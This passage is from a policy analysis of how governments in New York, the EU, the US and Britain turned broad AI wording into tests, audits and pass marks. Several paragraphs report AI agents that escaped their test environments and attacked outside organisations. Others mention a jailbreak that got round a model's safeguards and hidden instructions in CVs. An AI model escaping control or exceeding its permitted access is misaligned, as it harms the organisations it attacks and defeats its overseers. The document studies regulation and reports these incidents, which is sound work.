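For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each site, as a keen job seeker might. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60% is outside the law, but would be covered if it reversed the weights. Nobody outside the company can see the weights, so outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether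 an employer is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a good reason not to publish their audits. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

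The published results therefore probably make the software look fairer than it is. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues gathered 116 audits up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one.

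Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. Suppose 100 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36 of 280, and the ratio would fall to 0.43. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.62. The researchers say their assumption is unlikely to hold, and the true ratio is almost certainly between these extremes, but a published figure of 0.67 still looks far more exact than it is.

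Enforcement was weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The same post reports two complaints, which is very few for a system that depends on them, but rejected candidates who never hear about the software have no reason to file one.

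The city promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would benefit its business. The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from him in general. It is unclear whether hiring software is among his priorities.

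New York is the easiest of the three cases for defenders of the delay view to explain. The city chose a narrower word, defined it, and got a formula fairly quickly. But even though the test amounts to dividing one percentage by another, the agency needed two rounds of public comments and postponed enforcement twice before settling the details.

### State power, scope and borrowed yardsticks

State power certainly affects what happens to a system that fails China's tests, but it explains less well why those tests have numerical pass marks. No parliament had to approve the marks, and the Chinese authorities can refuse a filing. New York's agency is weak by comparison. It has no authority over software vendors based elsewhere and hardly enforced the law for two years, yet its rules contain an exact formula.

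Narrow scope explains these early tests better than broad wording does. In 2019 Canada's Treasury Board was directing the government's own departments, so it didn't have to persuade Parliament or any company. Ministers later tried to regulate private companies through a 2022 AI bill, which died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The government talked about "responsible" AI both times. New York limited its audits to hiring and promotion, and to sex and race, leaving out age and disability. China's list of 31 risks is broader, but its tests apply only to services that companies offer to the public.

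All three governments could also borrow an existing standard. Canadian officials had administrative law, Chinese officials had their rules on online content, and New York officials had the impact ratio from federal hiring guidelines. In each case, people had already largely decided what counts as a failure, usually long before anyone wrote an AI strategy.

The delay view does not yet explain why China set pass marks and Britain didn't, even though both started with vague adjectives in 2017. Its defenders can reply that the Chinese plan asked for indicators and the British Budget did not. They can also reply that the two countries were trying to measure different things, since most of the Chinese test is about what a chatbot may say. Both replies are fair, but the second implies that the choice of harm mattered more than the choice of adjective. Canada, China and New York are also all places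 where early numbers are known to exist, so they can't show how often vague wording leads to an early test.

In the general provisions of TC260-003, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons. It gave no question bank, sample size or pass mark for any of these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the passage. TC260-003 used the same word, *anquan*, to cover both subversive answers and self-copying AI, but officials had years of practice at recognising only subversive answers.

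## Europe's two sets of AI rules and their different speeds

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, four months after China's standards committee set pass marks for chatbots. The Act contains two sets of testing rules. One covers high-risk systems such as hiring software and grew out of the 2019 guidelines on "trustworthy" AI. The other covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and legislators added it late in the negotiations. The same institutions passed both in one law, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison between, say, China and Britain.

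The rules that legislators added last were the first to take effect. A timetable from the European Commission (2025) set the two main start dates one year apart. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, made the gap much longer.

| Rules | Original start date | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
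| High-risk systems in the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for the listed high-risk systems now start to apply 28 months after the rules for new general-purpose models. Legislators planned 12 months of this gap in 2024 and added the other 16 in 2026.

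### What Article 15 leaves to the provider

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, sets no minimum figure, and the Commission only has to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

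A supplier's choice of metric can matter more than the figure it declares. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right about 950 people, so its accuracy is 95%. A better tool finds 40 of the 50 suitable applicants but also shortlists 60 unsuitable ones. It is right about 930 people, so its accuracy is only 93%. If the suppliers instead declared the share of suitable applicants each tool found, the figures would be 0% and 80%. An inspector could object to plain accuracy here, because Article 9 requires metrics that suit the system's purpose. But no official text yet specifies which metric to use instead.

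The boundary between "robust" and "secure" also causes confusion. Article 15 treats robustness as resilience to errors and faults, and it puts attacks under cybersecurity, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. Machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to such inputs "robustness", so an engineer looking for robustness tests will find many that the Act classes under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models.

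A supplier of hiring software can still do a lot of testing today.

| Word in Article 15 | What the supplier can test now | What it has to decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the tool's choices with experienced recruiters' choices on past applications | Which metric, which applicants, and what figure is good enough |
| Robustness | Submit CVs with odd layouts, missing dates or scanning errors and count the changed decisions | Which faults to try, and how many changes are acceptable |
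| Cybersecurity | Try known attacks, such as hiding instructions in a CV | Which attacks, how many attempts, and what success rate is tolerable |

The 2026 regulation does help with cybersecurity by relying on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts. A high-risk system that meets those requirements now also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the 2024 act covers that requirement. As in Canada, China and New York, officials made progress where they could use existing criteria.

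### One finished standard

Legislators expected technical standards to settle most of the remaining questions. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them.

A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method must justify it. Before a published standard can create the presumption, the European Commission checks it against the Act and then submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

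So far the committee has finished one of the central standards, EN 18286 on quality management, which the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité lists as published. The standards on risk management and on a "trustworthiness framework" are still drafts, and the committee has 35 projects under way in total. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286 entered into force. It already calls the standard harmonised, although the presumption of conformity depends on the standard being listed in the Official Journal.

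A quality management standard covers how a company is run, including who approves changes, how staff keep records and what managers do about complaints. An auditor could confirm that a supplier follows it without running the hiring software. The other full European standard that Portail Qualité highlights from 2026 covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. These first standards therefore help to check whether an organisation is "responsible", but are of little use for checking whether its product is accurate.

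Smith's *What happened* lists several reasons for the delay. The subject is complex, the standards bodies have limited resources, and the timetable was tight from the start. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it must reach consensus. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international standards. The usual risk management standards, for instance, deal with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to the people affected by the organisation's product.

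In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. If a draft does well at public enquiry, they can skip the final vote, publish the standard and leave the remaining comments for the next version. This should save some months, but a supplier may have to follow a text with known faults until that version appears.

Article 41 of the Act, as published by the Council of the EU, also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline. The July 2026 regulation mentions the "delayed availability" of both standards and common specifications, so the Commission had evidently not filled the gap this way.

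### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until the tools for meeting them were available. Officials call this *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) the digital omnibus on AI. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would have applied to the listed systems six months after the Commission confirmed that suitable standards, specifications or guidance existed, and to products 12 months after. Without that confirmation, they would have applied to the listed systems on 2 December 2027 and to products on 2 August 2028.

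Legislators kept the proposal's two backstop dates but stopped tying the start of the rules to when the standards are ready. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, because it wanted a predictable timetable. Fixed dates also remove an incentive for delay, since under the proposal companies with experts on the standards committee could have gained months by slowing it down. However, the rules now can't start early if the standards arrive early.

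The final regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up authorities. It does not list unclear wording as a cause, although words like "appropriate" presumably made the standards harder to write.

Some systems will remain exempt for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that sells one copy of a hiring tool to a private employer on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

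### How far providers assess themselves

In seven of the Act's eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and credit, providers do the conformity assessment themselves, through a procedure called internal control. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these areas. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

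The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a member state. A similar condition applies to some products, such as toys. Where product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following standards, they may do so only if they have also followed standards that cover all the AI requirements.

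Without a standard to follow, a facial recognition company must therefore bring in an outside assessor, while a hiring-software company sets its own thresholds, tests against them and signs its own declaration. When the rules for hiring software take effect in December 2027, they will start at the second degree of obligation, a duty to test by a method the provider chooses. They could move close to the third degree once the Commission has accepted a standard for measuring accuracy.

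### Rules for the largest models

The Act's testing duty for general-purpose models covers those with "systemic risk", roughly meaning those capable enough to do large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

Developers can estimate this figure before they start training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training data), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. A model with 300 billion parameters and the same amount of data would take 1.8 × 10^25, which is over it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed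 the threshold, but may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size.

The threshold determines who has to test, not what counts as failure. It is also a crude measure of danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. Legislators anticipated this, so the Commission may change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it may add individual models that fall below it.

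Article 55 then requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The wording suggests a prescribed method, the third degree of obligation, but no official body has prescribed one. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice. Those that don't must show the Commission that they have another adequate way to comply.

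Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the duties began. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
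- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code sets no official pass mark for these dangers, and neither did China's TC260 when it mentioned similar ones in 2024. Each developer writes a safety framework, sets its own levels of unacceptable risk, tests the model against them and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

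One developer might decide not to release a model that, with its safeguards on, breaks into more than two of 20 simulated company networks, while another might use easier networks and allow five. The AI Office could challenge either choice, but there is no official figure to compare it with. The rules for general-purpose models are therefore also at the second degree, though they come with more detailed guidance than suppliers of hiring software have.

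In 2024, legislators allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. They removed that power in 2026, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity.

### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the Act delayed fines on developers by a year, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and restrict the model's sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

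The best-known use of these powers followed two incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

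Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. But *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use.

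A company could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the definition, so none of the duties apply to it. The Commission could answer that legislators would have had no reason to mention development if the duties began only at release. That answer is fairly strong for an early version of a model that the company later sold, but weaker for a model that was never released.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so it happened when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. If the Commission tries to impose a fine for the breach, a court may have to decide whether it has the power to do so.

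### Why the later rules started sooner

The first 12 months of the gap were deliberate. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) cites recital 179, which gives the rapid development and adoption of general-purpose models as the reason for the early start. This favours the view that new capabilities lead to testing, but it does not explain the other 16 months.

Both sets of rules use vague words. High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and general-purpose models need an "adequate" one. If anything, high-risk systems had the advantage, because the expert group had published its seven requirements in 2019. The code for general-purpose models did soon replace "systemic risk" with four named dangers, which fits the view that vague wording causes delay. But that view doesn't by itself explain why the code's drafters did this in about a year while the standards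 committee took much longer.

The faster group didn't have the easier measurement problem either. Nobody has a settled way to measure the chance that people lose control of a model, whereas counting a hiring tool's mistakes is fairly easy. But a harmonised standard gives companies legal protection, so its drafters want methods that most experts accept. The code can call for state-of-the-art tests and let developers replace them as research advances.

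The number of sectors probably matters more. JTC 21 is writing standards for systems that mark exams, assess loans and control medical devices, and an error rate that is tolerable in one can be unacceptable in another. Legislators accepted this point for machinery in 2026, when they moved it out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

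The general-purpose rules, by contrast, cover a small group of developers with similar products. Few companies can afford to train a model above the threshold, and several had already published safety frameworks by 2024. The code's drafters could start from those and tighten them. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the small number of companies and how much from the similarity of their products, because the rules had both advantages at once.

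Industry pressure is a weaker explanation on its own. Parts of the AI sector heavily criticised the Act in the weeks before August 2025, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, yet the general-purpose rules started on time. Pressure over the high-risk rules may have worked better because the missing standards gave companies a respectable argument for delay. Some critics also suspect that industry has too much influence over the standards. According to a European Ombudsman file, one complainant questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on JTC 21. These questions are reasonable, but they don't show that companies slowed work on the standards.

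The duty that started first covers models the 2019 guidelines never singled out, which counts against the view that broad wording leads to tests. Supporters of that view can reply that when ChatGPT appeared, legislators already had a bill built on those guidelines and only had to add a chapter. The Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, so a separate law on general-purpose models would probably have arrived much later. If so, the broad wording mainly sped up rules that it didn't describe.

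The 2026 regulation also adds a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, citing the widespread use of such systems as a reason. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation was adopted, while the rules for hiring software were postponed to the end of 2027 by the same regulation.

The ban also covers systems whose makers never intended them to produce such images, if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. A company can hardly know whether its image generator falls under the ban without trying to make it produce the images, so the ban works much like a duty to test. If, say, three attempts in 1,000 succeed, the company still has to judge for itself whether its safeguards "reliably prevent" the harm.

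## What happened to testing when the United States and Britain changed their words

The European Union kept the word "trustworthy" in its AI law while postponing some of the law's testing rules. The United States and Britain have instead replaced the approving terms in their AI policy since 2023, the United States several times. If wording shapes measurement, the tests should have changed when the words did. Supporters of broad wording would also expect a government that drops its phrase to struggle to keep up the testing built on it.

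Officials can change a *label*, which is the name of an office, duty or technology, or a *scope*, which is the list of things somebody has to test. They often change both on the same day, and most of the changes below came with a new president or a jump in what models can do.

| Date | Old wording | New wording | What else changed around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, US | "trustworthy" | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | A new president since 2021; the release of ChatGPT |
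| January 2025, US | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "global AI dominance" | A new president |
| February 2025, Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | A push for AI investment by the government elected in 2024 |
| April 2025, US | "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "high-impact" | The same new president, who opposed diversity policies |
| June 2025, US | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same new president |
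| June 2026, US | "global AI dominance" | "innovation and security" | Models with much stronger hacking skills |
| September 2026, US | "artificial intelligence" | "super intelligence" | Reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control |

### "Trustworthy" in America, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019, President Trump told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to plan for technical standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. His executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave NIST 180 days to write the plan but did not require anyone to test AI systems.

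The Trump administration's 2020 order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, requires civilian agencies to ensure that their AI applications are "regularly tested against" nine principles. An agency that sorts tax returns with software could test whether the software is "accurate, reliable, and effective" by counting errors, but it is hard to see what it would count to test whether the software is "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values".

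The order gives no method or pass mark for any of its nine principles, but it requires agencies to list their AI systems, check them for inconsistencies with the order, and fix or retire any that are inconsistent. On paper, "trustworthy" therefore brought a second-degree duty for agencies as early as 2020. The Stanford implementation study found that, in practice, outsiders could rarely tell whether agencies complied.

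NIST gave the word more content in January 2023, when it published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework breaks trustworthiness into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system gives valid and reliable results, does not endanger people, and holds up against attacks and unexpected events. Its users can find out how it reached a result and what that result means, and somebody answers for the system and is open about it. It also protects people's privacy and treats them fairly, which means its makers have to keep harmful bias under control.

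NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the other characteristics, since a system that doesn't work can hardly be trustworthy in any other way. It also warns that they can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data is scarce. Organisations that use the framework are supposed to evaluate each characteristic and record the results, but they choose the metrics and decide how much risk to accept. The framework is voluntary, so it belongs at the first degree of obligation.

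This vocabulary has lasted better than any other in American AI policy. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency has since retitled, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. That instruction would change the scope of "trustworthy" without changing the label.

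### The reporting duty of October 2023

President Biden's order added "safe" and "secure" to "trustworthy" and tied the two added words directly to testing. According to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), making AI safe and secure requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".

Biden's eight principles also covered workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy, but the strictest duty on companies was much narrower. The Commerce Department had to require developers of the most capable models to report on their training plans, security and *red-teaming*, meaning tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

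The general threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 trillion parameters to reach it, so the 300-billion-parameter model in the European example would have been far below it.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of "any" red-team tests they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that hadn't run such tests had nothing to report. Once the guidance existed, companies would have to report results from tests based on it. A lawyer could argue that this implied a duty to run those tests, but the order never states one. The order is best described as a first-degree arrangement with compulsory reporting.

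The four subjects also leave out discrimination. The order condemns it at length and includes "discriminatory outputs" in its definition of red-teaming, but developers did not have to report on it separately. So even under the broadest phrase the United States has used, "trustworthy" added little to the binding requirements, which concerned "safe" and "secure".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The duty to report disappeared along with the phrase, but the change of wording can't explain the loss of the duty, because Trump revoked the whole order at once. He kept the same statutory definition of AI.

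Some testing continued under older agreements. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not cover every leading company or guarantee that the public would see the results. They were also voluntary, so there was nothing to revoke, which may be why they outlasted the order.

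### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

The clearest before-and-after comparison concerns the US government's own software. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, which set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025, under Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI.

| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
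|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, and those whose output directly affects safety | Those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety |
| Testing before use | Test how well the system performs in real-world conditions | Test before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
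| Outside view | Evaluation by people who did not develop the system | Independent review as part of the impact assessment |
| Discrimination | For rights-impacting AI, assess effects on equity and fairness and mitigate algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| If the agency doesn't comply | Stop using the system, unless it has a waiver or extension | Stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
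| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The duty to test before deployment remained. If a vendor won't show an agency its model, OMB said the agency can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. Under both memos, agencies choose the metrics and decide what result is good enough, so the duty stayed at the second degree.

The 2025 memo dropped the 2024 memo's separate duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a benefits agency tests fraud-detection software on 10,000 honest claimants, 9,000 of them under 65 and 1,000 older. The software wrongly flags 180 of the younger claimants (2%) and 120 of the older ones (12%), which is 3% overall. The 2024 memo required the agency to look for that gap and reduce it. Under the 2025 memo, the agency has to test the software and consider civil rights, but it could plausibly report only the 3% and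 go ahead. Anti-discrimination law still applies, but someone has to notice the gap before they can sue over it.

OMB defined both "rights-impacting" and "high-impact" by reference to people's rights, so it could have kept the fairness check under the new term as easily as it kept the performance test. It dropped the check under a president who was removing diversity and equity programmes across the government. His politics explain the omission better than the change of adjective does, although "rights-impacting" may suggest a fairness check more strongly than "high-impact".

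The word "bias" stayed in use, but its meaning changed. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", two requirements he called "Unbiased AI Principles". An official who measures bias for that order looks for political slant in a chatbot's answers, whereas under the 2024 memo they would have compared error rates between groups of people.

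### Three names for the American institute

The US AI Safety Institute opened within NIST after Biden's order. Its stated mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, but the tests it published were narrower. In November and December 2024 it released results for one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both tested jointly with its British counterpart. The testers examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. For Anthropic's model, they also tested how well the safeguards held up. They published nothing on hiring, credit or unequal treatment.

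In late May 2025 the Trump administration was planning to rename the AI Safety Institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). One of Axios' sources had seen a draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June the government instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "Safety" from the name. If the draft described the body's tasks accurately, officials saw the word as optional.

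The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is sharper in tone. Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet the tasks listed below his remarks include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, much of which would have fitted the old institute.

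Carvao (2025) argued that the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie's reading fits the testing of American models better, since the subjects tested stayed much the same. But Carvao is right that the priorities changed. The stated mission no longer mentioned "individual rights", and CAISI now had to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them, and resist "burdensome" regulation abroad.

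The new tasks soon led to new measurements. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Besides this ordinary security test, CAISI counted how often the models repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. China's standard requires chatbots to avoid content that the party objects to. Officials in both countries were now scoring chatbots on political content, and they would score some of the same answers in opposite ways.

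In autumn 2026, CAISI took its third name, CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that two references to a particular NIST laboratory now say "NIST staff".

CAISSI has more serious problems than its name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or deference to industry could influence the findings, while others hope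 the center will gain prominence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The new name can't be why the reports stopped, because Congress was already asking about the halt in August. NIST still publishes some of the center's work, and is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", which means how much better people do a task with AI than without it. In a simple version, if 20 of 100 volunteers complete a laboratory protocol without help and 35 of another 100 complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But the draft is about methods, and the latest evaluations of named models on NIST's pages, which cover the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, date from before the name change.

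### A secret test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose title promises "innovation and security". The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a test in three steps:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
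3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners".

Suppose the benchmark consists of 20 break-ins and the threshold is 12. A model that completes 14 would be covered, and its developer could offer the government an early look or decline. Like the EU's computing threshold, this one only determines who gets extra scrutiny, and a high score doesn't stop a release. A direct test of hacking is a better guide to danger than a count of computing operations, but it doesn't measure other dangers.

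| Danger | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI and CAISSI tasks, 2025–26 | Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Companies report test results | Named as a focus | The only subject of the benchmark |
| Biological weapons | Companies report test results | Named as a focus | Not mentioned |
| Chemical weapons | Part of the definition of covered models | Named as a focus | Not mentioned |
| Escape from human control | Part of the definition; companies report tests for self-replication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
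| Backdoors and foreign influence | Not in the reporting duty | Assessed in adversaries' models | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination | In the definition of red-teaming only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from "safety" to "security", that is, from aligning AI with human values to protecting it from threats such as cyberattacks. The table only partly fits that description, because hacking was already near the top of the list in 2023. The main change is that other subjects dropped out of the newest instrument, though CAISI can still test for them under its voluntary agreements.

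A rise in capability probably explains the focus on hacking better than the word "security" does. The incidents of summer 2026 are a less likely cause. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed the framework weeks after rogue agents broke into real companies. But Trump had ordered it in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Australia's July speech also came before the disclosure, but Trump's order was already about security.

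The early access period also changed, while the vocabulary stayed roughly the same. An earlier draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Whatever the wording, a government evaluator with 90 days could try three times as many attacks as one with 30, or repeat the promising ones.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration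 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on them and attackers could learn from them. It is less clear why the public can't know what kinds of skill the benchmark covers or when it began. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, neither of which would require revealing the questions.

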